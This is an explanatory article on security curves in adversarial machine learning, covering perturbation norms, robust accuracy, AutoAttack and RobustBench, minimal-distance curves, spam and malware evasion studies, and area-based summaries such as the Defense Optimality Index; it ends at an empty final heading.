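# Security curves: model accuracy against perturbation budget, and how minimum-norm attacks measure it in one run

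## Adversarial examples, perturbation norms and robust accuracy

A security curve is a graph of a machine-learning model's accuracy against the size of the changes that an attacker may make to its inputs. It is used in research on adversarial robustness. The field grew out of work published in 2014 by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers then proposed many defences. In 2021, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote in *RobustBench* that the literature had grown to more than 3,000 papers, but that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail. Much of the field's work since then has been on measuring robustness, mostly in image classifiers, where an input is a grid of numbers and the size of a change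 is easy to define.

### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs one number, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a cat and returns 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for frog. It predicts cat. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, here 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9.

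Now suppose someone slightly changes a few pixels, and the logits move to 3.5, 3.8 and −0.9. The margin falls to −0.3 and the prediction becomes dog. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and the list of changes to its pixels is the perturbation. For an input x with true class y and logit f_c(x) for each class c, the margin is f_y(x) minus the largest f_c(x) among the classes other than y. A perturbation δ succeeds when the margin at x + δ is negative and x + δ contains only valid pixel values. Any wrong class counts, unless the attacker is aiming for a particular one.

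### How large is a change?

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. Four norms are in common use, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. For example, a grey image might have four pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Perturbation A changes the pixels by +8, −8, 0 and +4. Perturbation B darkens the third pixel by 12 and leaves the others unchanged.

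| Norm | What it measures | Size of A | Size of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many values change | 3 | 1 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 20 | 12 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 12 | 12 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 8 | 12 |

Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double its l0 size, but it is commonly called one. The two perturbations have the same l2 size. An attacker limited to 10 in l-infinity could use A but not B, while one limited to 15 in l1 could use B but not A. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attack an evaluation covers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model that withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may do much worse against strong changes to a few pixels.

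The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions. An l-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value of every pixel at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps.

Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by 8/255, which gives a perturbation with an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for these images. But that l2 budget also allows a single colour value to change by 127/255, which the l-infinity budget does not.

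### Robust accuracy at one budget

For a given norm and budget ε, a model's robust accuracy ρ(ε) is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. This is a worst-case measure, so an image counts as a failure if even one perturbation within the budget changes a correct prediction, even if a million random perturbations leave it intact. An image that the model misclassifies unmodified counts as a failure at every budget. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals accuracy on unmodified images, or clean accuracy. A security curve plots ρ(ε) over a range of budgets.

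Nobody can compute ρ(ε) for a large network by trying every allowed perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-step values (up to eight steps either way, or no change), so one photograph can have a 3,780-digit number of candidate images. Some exact methods avoid this enumeration, but they do not scale to large models. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that the problem is NP-hard for lp-norm budgets even with single-layer networks, so an exact method that stays fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

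Evaluators therefore estimate robust accuracy with bounds. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a misclassifying perturbation. If it finds one within the budget, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, there may be no such perturbation, or the search may have been too weak to find it. The share of inputs on which an attack fails is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can be much higher than the true value. Certification methods prove for some inputs that no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, and the share of these inputs is a lower bound.

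The two bounds can nearly meet. One small network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under a strong standard set of attacks, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. However, its developers trained it for certification, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For most models the proven bound is far below the true value, and the attack-based bound is usually much closer. The field reports attack results as "robust accuracy", although these estimates can only be too high.

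### Gradients, queries and adversarial training

Robustness evaluations usually give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including every learned weight. The main benefit is that the attacker can compute gradients. A forward pass runs an image through the network and produces the logits. A backward pass then works back from a function of the logits, such as the margin, to the pixels, and computes the rate at which that function changes with each input value. These rates together form the gradient.

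In the four-pixel image, suppose the margin changes at rates of −0.02, +0.03, +0.001 and −0.01 per step of brightness in the four pixels. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8 steps lowers the margin by brightening the first and last pixels and darkening the other two, each by 8 steps. The predicted drop is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.008 + 0.08, or about 0.49, which would turn a starting margin of 0.4 negative. The prediction is only approximate because the rates shift as the image changes, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

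Those repeated passes account for most of an attack's computation. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one query, so a run of 500 steps with one of each uses 1,000 queries. Black-box attacks, which have access only to the model's outputs, use only forward passes and must find a useful direction by trial and error.

In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, developers use the same attack methods to perturb images while the model trains, and teach it the correct labels for those images. The resulting models keep part of their accuracy under attack but usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

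RobustBench shows the size of both effects on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% at the same budget. The loss of clean accuracy has persisted since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's defended models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the defended models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average in this CIFAR-10 setting.

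### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the result depends as much on the strength of the attack as on the model. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 and that needs no tuning. The first two attacks follow gradients within the budget and adjust their own step sizes, but they optimise different functions. The third looks for small perturbations towards chosen wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that can succeed where gradients are unreliable. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence and tries each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 queries for a run at one budget.

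The extra effort of running AutoAttack lowers the measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, a ResNet-101 network had 46.5% accuracy under a single gradient attack of 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. For the strongest of the four, a Swin-L transformer, the figures were 63.9% and 62.3%. The gap between the attacks was 4.3 percentage points for the ResNet-101 and 1.6 for the Swin-L, so even a comparison between two models can depend on the attack.

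RobustBench publishes rankings of models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its l-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and it also ranks CIFAR-10 models at an l2 budget of 0.5. Croce and colleagues excluded from the rankings models whose gradients are zero, models with random elements and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, arguing that such designs often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. A separate column lists the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced.

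In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking listed 98 defended models. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to an already trained network, ranked second. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would put it first, but falls to 73.10% under an adapted attack that replaces the added operation with a better-behaved function when computing gradients. On the CIFAR-100 ranking, the adapted attack also lowers a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy, from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25%.

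This matters for the ImageNet ranking, where Bunzel counted 30 models. A MeanSparse version of Swin-L ranked first, with 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Given what happened to MeanSparse on the other two datasets, that figure could well be a few points too high.

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in the rankings dated from 2024. The rankings are still the common reference; for example, Reznik and colleagues took 17 of their 21 test models from the top of the ImageNet list. Their experiment gives reason not to read too much into a high rank. They generated images on which two robust models confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four main models matched individual participants' choices about half the time, which is chance level, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. Robust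 accuracy at 4/255 measures stability under small changes to natural photographs, and a model can score well on it while placing the boundaries between categories quite differently from people.

Robust accuracy of 100% is not a realistic target either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues started from the gap on CIFAR-10 between clean accuracy near 100% and robust accuracy barely above 70%. Researchers choose budgets small enough that no permitted change should alter the true label, but this does not always hold. In a small test with the AutoAttack images that defeated their best model, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer fit their original labels. The leading model is 26 points below 100% at 8/255, but only about 16 points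 below human accuracy if that estimate is right. The ranking does not include the same model's accuracy at 4/255 or 12/255.

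## What a security curve is and how to read it

RobustBench lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. These are two points on the model's security curve. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. If both figures are exact, accuracy is between 73.71% and 93.68% at 4/255 and at most 73.71% at 12/255. To draw the rest of the curve, an evaluator needs the size of the smallest change to each image that makes the model misclassify it.

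### From minimal distances to a curve

That number is the input's minimal distance, measured in whichever norm the evaluation uses. If the model already misclassifies the unmodified input, the attacker needs no change and the minimal distance is zero. The model withstands every perturbation of size at most ε exactly when the minimal distance is larger than ε, so robust accuracy is a simple count. For n test inputs with minimal distances d₁, …, dₙ,

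ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n.

Scionis and colleagues define the curve this way. The inequality is strict because an input with a minimal distance of exactly 3/255 fails at a budget of 3/255.

The cumulative distribution function F(ε) gives the share of minimal distances that are at most ε. The security curve ρ(ε) gives the share that are larger than ε, so ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε). A survival curve in a medical trial has the same form, with time in place of perturbation size.

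Suppose a test set has ten inputs whose l-infinity minimal distances, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31.

| Budget ε | Inputs with a larger minimal distance | ρ(ε) | F(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4/255 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 31/255 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The graph falls in steps. It starts at 0.9, drops to 0.8 at a budget of 1/255 and to 0.7 at 3/255, stays there until 5/255, and so on. Each step is 0.1 high because each input is a tenth of the test set. Published curves look smooth only because they use more inputs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so one image moves the curve by 0.01 percentage points.

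In practice, evaluators use the smallest distances that an attack found, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

An input that the model already gets wrong should have a distance of zero, but some attacks search for any change from the model's own prediction, so they can report a positive distance for it. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) therefore counts an input only if the distance found exceeds the threshold and the model's original prediction is correct. Without the second condition, if the misclassified input in the example needed a change of 5/255 to switch labels, the curve would start at 1.0 and be 0.8 at 4/255 instead of 0.7.

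*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines "adversarial frequency" as the share of inputs whose predicted label can change within an l-infinity distance of ε, whether or not that label was correct. One minus this frequency also falls as ε grows, but it starts at 1 for almost any model, however inaccurate, because it measures how stable the predictions are. A model that gave every image the same label would score 1 at every ε.

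### Intercept, slope, median and end point

The curve's height at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy, which is 0.9 in the example. A perturbation of size zero in any norm leaves the input unchanged, so a model's l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity curves all start at the same point and then separate.

The slope shows where the minimal distances lie. The example curve drops by 0.2 between 4/255 and 6/255 because one input has a minimal distance of 5/255 and another has 6/255. The curve is flat between 20/255 and 31/255, so an attacker who raises the budget from 20/255 to 30/255 defeats no further inputs. A long flat stretch at the left of the graph is a good sign, because it means that few correctly classified inputs are close to an error. A flat stretch at an accuracy of 0.1 only means that a few unusually resistant inputs remain.

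The median distance is the budget at which half of the inputs fail. The example curve stays at 0.5 from 6/255 until 9/255, and the usual formula takes the midpoint, 7.5/255. Research on minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest misclassifying perturbation, often reports the median alone. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose settings for such an attack, because a few extreme distances affect it less than they affect the mean. If the most resistant input had a distance of 131/255 instead of 31/255, the median would stay at 7.5/255, but the mean, which equals the area under the curve, would double from 10/255 to 20/255.

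The curve reaches zero at the largest minimal distance in the test set, here 31/255. This point is the least stable feature of the curve because it depends on one input. Without that input, the curve would reach zero at 20/255.

No model's curve can stay high at every budget. With an l-infinity budget of 127.5/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform mid-grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so if there are ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 0.1. A person looking at the grey image could not do better, so low accuracy at the far right of a graph is not necessarily a fault in the model.

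### Spam filters and malware detectors

The security curve comes from research on security software, where the attackers were spammers and malware authors and the inputs were seldom images. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, 2014) proposed that designers simulate attacks of increasing strength before deploying a classifier. Standard tests rely on the assumption that future data will resemble past data, and adversaries have a strong incentive to make it differ.

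One of their experiments used spam filters. Each filter added up the weights of the distinct words in an email and treated a high total as a sign of spam. The researchers took 20,000 emails in chronological order from a public collection, trained the filters on the first half and tested them on the second. They compared eight filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could either insert words typical of legitimate mail or disguise words typical of spam. The horizontal axis showed the maximum number of words the spammer could change in each spam email.

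The best attack on such a filter is easy to find, because each change lowers the total by a fixed amount and the spammer can make the most effective changes first. Suppose an email has a total of 2.0, the filter lets through anything below 0, and the three most effective changes lower the total by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even the best two changes only bring the total down to 0.4, but the third brings it to −0.1, so the email's minimal distance is three words. The curve for such a filter is therefore exact, which is hardly ever true for a deep network.

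The eight filters performed almost equally well on unmodified email, so an ordinary test gave no strong reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. A logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, but all eight reached zero after between 30 and 50 changed words, when every spam email got through. Biggio and his co-authors plotted a detection score on the vertical axis instead of plain accuracy. The score covers only the settings at which a filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate email, because losing real messages is much worse than receiving some spam.

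Text has no obvious equivalent of pixel brightness, so choosing a distance takes some judgement. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues apply the same framework to malware in PDF files. They argue that the distance should reflect the effort or other resources the attacker needs to make the changes. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. An attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it, so a suitable measure must also rule out some changes.

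A word count meets these requirements only roughly. Disguising the name of the advertised product counts as the same size of change as adding a harmless word at the end. The spam experiment also altered lists of words, not the emails themselves, so it does not show whether a message with 30 changes would still be readable or still work as an advertisement.

*Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), uses the name "security evaluation curve". In one example, they plotted accuracy against the l2 budget for three classifiers for the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One classifier rejected inputs that looked too unlike its training data. This helped only against small perturbations, and it lowered accuracy somewhat when there was no attack.

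Biggio and Roli use the term more broadly than later work on images. Their measure of attack strength can also be the number of malicious examples that an attacker plants in the training data. The 2014 paper plots such a curve for a network intrusion detector, with up to 50% of the training set contaminated. One setting of the detector was slightly better with clean training data but fell behind the alternative at about 1% contamination. The alternative was almost unaffected until contamination exceeded 30%.

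A contamination curve is read in much the same way, but the formula for ρ(ε) does not apply to it. Planted training data changes the model and so affects its predictions on all test inputs at once, which means no input has its own minimal distance. The curve may also rise in places, because further contamination could happen to correct an earlier error.

### Names and mirror images

In image classification, the same graph has several names. Scionis and colleagues call it a robustness-perturbation curve, while Cinà and colleagues and Mura and colleagues call it a robustness evaluation curve. The vertical axis matters more than the name, because many papers plot failures instead of accuracy, which turns the graph upside down.

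The most common version shows the attack success rate, ASR(ε). Cinà and colleagues define it as the share of test inputs for which the attack found a perturbation of size at most ε that causes misclassification, and they define robust accuracy as 1 − ASR(ε). With exact distances, the success rate in the ten-input example equals F(ε) in the table, which is 0.3 at 4/255 and 0.8 at 16/255.

The conversion works only if the success rate covers the whole test set and counts the inputs the model already gets wrong as successes. If an evaluator leaves those inputs out, the attack at 8/255 defeats four of the nine remaining inputs, a success rate of 44%. Subtracting that from one gives 56%, which the evaluator then has to multiply by the clean accuracy of 0.9 to get the robust accuracy of 50%.

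The falling version of the graph can differ in a similar way. *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, by Šircelj and Skočaj, plots "relative accuracy". If this means accuracy divided by clean accuracy, every model starts at 1 and the example curve is at 0.56 at 8/255. This makes it easier to compare how fast two models lose accuracy, but it hides any difference in clean accuracy.

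*HO-FMN* describes a curve of robust accuracy that falls as the budget grows, but its equation 6, as printed, gives a rising curve. The equation counts the inputs for which the perturbation found is smaller than ε and causes a misclassification. Code that follows it would therefore plot the attack's success rate instead of robust accuracy. For the ten-input example, the equation gives 0.3 at 4/255, where robust accuracy is 0.7. Both are 0.5 at 8/255, so checking only that budget would not reveal the mismatch.

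Subtracting the result from one nearly fixes the equation, but it also uses "smaller than ε" where the definition of robust accuracy requires "at most ε". The two differ when a distance exactly equals the budget. After the subtraction, the equation would still give 0.8 instead of 0.7 at a budget of 3/255, and 1.0 instead of the clean accuracy of 0.9 at zero. For l2 distances, this rarely matters above zero because they hardly ever equal a chosen budget exactly. In the l0 norm, every distance is a whole number, so the error shifts the entire curve by one unit.

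Two earlier papers use the name "robustness curve" for a graph of errors. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defines it, for a given norm and data distribution, as the classifier's error at each ε under perturbations of up to that size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) describes the same curve as the distribution of the shortest distances to a decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Because the curve plots error, it rises from the clean error rate, and the better model has the lower line.

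### Accuracy under random noise

A graph of accuracy against the strength of random noise can have the same axis labels as a security curve, but it is usually much higher because random changes largely cancel out. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's margin is a linear function of an image's 3,072 colour values, with weights of equal size. An attacker shifts every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each value by the same amount typically has a net effect smaller than the attacker's by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

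If such noise is applied to the ten inputs at a strength of 31/255, the most fragile correctly classified input, whose minimal distance is 1/255, still has about a 96% chance of keeping its label. The other eight are practically certain to keep theirs. Average accuracy stays at about 0.9, while robust accuracy at the same budget is zero. Real networks are not this regular, and the gap between average and robust accuracy is smaller when a few pixels matter much more than the rest.

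Experiments on malware detectors found a similar gap. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) reports security evaluation curves for 28,874 malware samples, which plot detection rate on the vertical axis. The attack altered the record of which system functions a program calls. Adding 12 well-chosen features lowered the detection rate to 9.9%, while adding features at random did not lower it.

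*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes a test in which researchers appended up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious programs. When they used gradients to choose the bytes, 60% of the programs evaded MalConv, a neural network that detects malware. Random bytes had little effect. A graph of accuracy against random noise can therefore help predict how a model will handle faulty sensors or poor transmission, but not how it will perform against an attacker.

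### Plots of attack progress against queries

Papers on attacks often include another falling graph, which shows how an attack improves as the number of queries increases. The vertical axis may be the distance found so far or the accuracy that remains at one fixed perturbation budget. For the input with a minimal distance of 9/255, an attack might have found a misclassifying perturbation of size 15/255 after 100 queries, one of 11/255 after 500 and one of 9.5/255 after 1,000. On a progress plot for a budget of 10/255, this input counts as robust at 500 queries but not at 1,000, although the model and the budget are the same.

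A single query limit applies to a whole security curve. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, stop each attack after 2,000 queries, keep the smallest misclassifying perturbation found for each input, and draw the curve from those distances. Papers use "budget" for both the number of queries and the perturbation size. A larger perturbation budget is a point further right on the same curve, whereas a larger query budget produces a new curve, usually a lower one, because the attack has had more time to find small perturbations. Where a progress plot levels off, the attack has stopped improving, but the distances it has found may still be well above the minimal ones.

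## What the whole curve shows that one budget hides

Papers on adversarial robustness often compare models at a single perturbation budget. Niklas Risse and two co-authors reviewed 22 papers from machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 for *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five for a few, and five for the whole range.

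### One value leaves the others open

Robust accuracy is defined only at a given perturbation budget, and the only general constraint across budgets is that it never rises as the budget grows. Two models' curves can therefore start at different clean accuracies, fall at different rates, and cross.

Suppose model A has the ten minimal distances from the earlier example: 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31, in units of 1/255. On the same inputs, in the same order, model B has distances of 0, 0, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 12.

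| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(0), clean accuracy | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ρ(4/255) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ρ(8/255) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ρ(16/255) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Median distance | 7.5/255 | 10/255 |
| Mean distance | 10/255 | 8.4/255 |

An evaluator who tests only at 8/255 sees a 30-point lead for B and no sign that B fails on every input at 12/255.

Adding more budgets does not remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a data distribution with two classifiers, one more robust at every budget on the first list and the other more robust at every budget on the second. However, large reversals cannot happen often. If a model leads by 5 points at one budget and trails by 5 at a larger one, it must have lost at least 10 points in between, because the other model's accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

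The rest of the curve would not matter if every attacker had a budget of exactly 8/255. The argument for the curve therefore also depends on no single budget deserving all the attention, which is the premise people can reasonably dispute.

### Crossings between real models

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark built on curves, plots accuracy against budget for 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Its main example of curves that cross compares two forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES. PGD-AT has the higher clean accuracy, 87.3% against 84.9%, but TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255 under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps. TRADES is still ahead at 0.05, but PGD-AT leads again at 0.15. This second reversal is weak evidence, since 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget.

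In the same benchmark, the curves of two CIFAR-10 models cross at more ordinary budgets. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions, while Convex is trained with a method designed to make robustness provable. RSE has the higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 66.3%. Under the same gradient attack, the median distance is 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so at a budget of 0.017, or about 4/255, RSE's accuracy is still above 50% and Convex's is below. At 8/255, Convex has the higher accuracy, 34.3% against 23.5%.

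Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal between two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained adversarially and the other trained with a provable bound on its errors. At a budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had higher robust accuracy, 62% against 57%. The other network led by 43% to 32% at 4/255 and by 27% to 8% at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range papers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

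A single budget can also hide a difference between models if it is too large. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) trained image classifiers with and without pooling layers, which condense neighbouring values into one. They report 0% robust accuracy for both versions at 8/255. At 2/255, a ResNet-18 network scored 1.1% under AutoAttack without pooling and 17.2% with max-pooling. One more budget was enough to reveal this difference, but an evaluator has to know which budget to choose.

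### Rankings of 30 defences

*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, has the largest set of comparisons. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks across those budgets. Under l-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

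Rank changes can make small differences in accuracy look large. At the standard l2 budget of 0.5, the defences in seventh and fourteenth place are 6 points apart, at 68.2% and 62.2%, so a modest change in accuracy can move a model past six others. The rank changes also cover the entire range of budgets, including small ones where many models still do well and large ones where most models' accuracy is close to zero.

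Reversals beyond the standard budget seem to be less common, at least under l-infinity. Scionis and colleagues show one l2 pair and one l-infinity pair whose order flips there. The l-infinity pair, I1 and I3 on ImageNet, is the only one they report observing under that norm. I3 leads by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets.

Their other results imply that more of the l-infinity curves cross. I3 has the highest accuracy of all ten ImageNet models at 4/255, but three of the others have a larger area under their curves, so each of those three curves must be above I3's at some other budget. We can't tell from the areas whether the curves cross below or above 4/255.

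How misleading the standard budget is depends on the norm. For l-infinity on CIFAR-10, the most widely used setting, ranking the 20 models by area instead of accuracy at 8/255 moves none of them by more than two places. Under l2, C8 rises from fourteenth place at a budget of 0.5 to third by area, and C9 rises from fifteenth to seventh. A likely reason is that 12 of the 20 models were trained against l-infinity attacks, which gives their l-infinity curves similar shapes. C8 was trained against l1 attacks, and C9 against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together.

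### Rankings under different norms

C6, trained against l-infinity attacks, ranks first by area under the security curve for l-infinity, but thirteenth for l0, fourteenth for l1 and sixteenth for l2. C16, trained against l0 attacks, ranks first for l0 and eighteenth for each of the other three norms.

C10 and C11 make a cleaner comparison because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group. The group trained C10 against l-infinity attacks and C11 against l2 attacks.

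| Rank by area among 20 models | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C10 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The two models are three places apart under l-infinity, the norm that favours C10, and 12 to 14 places apart under the others. However, a model can do well across norms. On ImageNet, I4, I9 and I10 are among the top four under all four norms.

Which of two models is more robust can depend on the norm, even for linear classifiers. An input's l-infinity distance to a linear classifier's decision boundary is its margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and its l2 distance is the margin divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. Suppose the input has four pixels, and one model puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel and 0 on the rest, while another puts 0.5 on each. If the input's margin is 1 in the first model and 1.5 in the second, its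 l-infinity distances are 1 and 0.75, but its l2 distances are 1 and 1.5. The first model is therefore more robust on this input in l-infinity, and the second in l2.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* shows that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear model's curve, by a factor that differs between models, so curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another. A deep network's curve can also change shape.

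### The area under a complete curve is the mean distance

An evaluator who wants one number for a whole curve can use the area under it, often abbreviated AUREC. For a single input with minimal distance dᵢ, the curve has a height of 1 until the budget reaches dᵢ and 0 afterwards. It encloses a rectangle of height 1 and width dᵢ, so its area is dᵢ. The security curve is the average of these single-input curves, and its area is therefore the average of their areas:

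∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ.

Here 1[dᵢ > ε] equals 1 when the distance exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Model A's ten distances add up to 100/255, so the area under its curve is their mean, 10/255. Adding the strips under the graph gives the same area. In units of 1/255, the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 and so on, until the curve reaches zero at 31/255.

A has the larger area under the complete curve, but stopping at a maximum budget can reverse the order, because every larger distance then counts as that maximum. With a limit of 16/255, A's distances of 20/255 and 31/255 both count as 16/255, and its area falls to 8.1/255. B's area stays at 8.4/255, now the larger of the two, because none of its distances exceeds 12/255.

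### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues use the area to rank defences without choosing a reference budget. For each input, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every input. A model's Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Both integrals run to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. By then every model's own curve has also reached zero, so both curves are complete and the index is a ratio of mean distances:

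DOI = (mean distance of the model) / (mean over inputs of the largest distance in the pool).

If A and B are the only models in the pool, the frontier distances are 0, 1, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 14, 20 and 31, with a mean of 11.5. A's index is 10/11.5, or 0.87, and B's is 8.4/11.5, or 0.73. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, C6 has the highest l-infinity score, 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for C4. C6's mean distance is therefore about 5% larger than C4's, although C4 is slightly more accurate at 8/255, with 67.9% compared with 66.7%.

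All models in a pool share the same denominator, so the index always ranks them by mean distance. Adding a strong model can raise the frontier and so lower the other models' scores, but it cannot change their order.

The inputs that are hardest to attack contribute most to the index. A's two most resistant inputs account for 51 of its 100 units of distance, while its five most fragile inputs account for 15. A is ranked by its mean distance, and raising its largest distance from 31/255 to 41/255 would increase that mean as much as adding 2/255 to the distance of each of the five fragile inputs. The second improvement matters far more to someone worried about small, hard-to-notice changes.

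This weighting matters in the l2 results. At a budget of 0.5, C6 and C8 have almost equal robust accuracy (62.7% and 62.2%), but their indices are 54.2% and 73.9%. C8's mean distance is 36% larger, so its accuracy must be much higher in some other part of the range. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show which part, and advise choosing between defences based on the budgets at which robustness matters for the intended use.

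The ranking requires no reference budget, but it gives an accuracy gain at ε = 40/255 the same weight as an equal gain at ε = 4/255, so describing it as independent of ε is only partly right.

### The median and the area as summaries

In the example, the median distance favours B, by 10/255 to 7.5/255, while the area favours A.

The median is useful when an attack badly overestimates a few distances, because extreme values have little effect on it, but it ignores most of the curve's shape. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, two defences had the same median distance of 0.008 under one attack, but their accuracies at 8/255 were 3.2% and 12.2%. The median is also zero for any model with a clean accuracy below 50%, however robust it is on the images it gets right.

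*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2019) recommends the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget. Reporting both gives more information and requires no further attacks. For example, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a mean l2 distance of 0.81 and a median of 0.73 for one adversarially trained network. The higher mean indicates that some inputs have distances well above the median. Still, neither number can show whether two curves cross.

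### The case for one agreed budget

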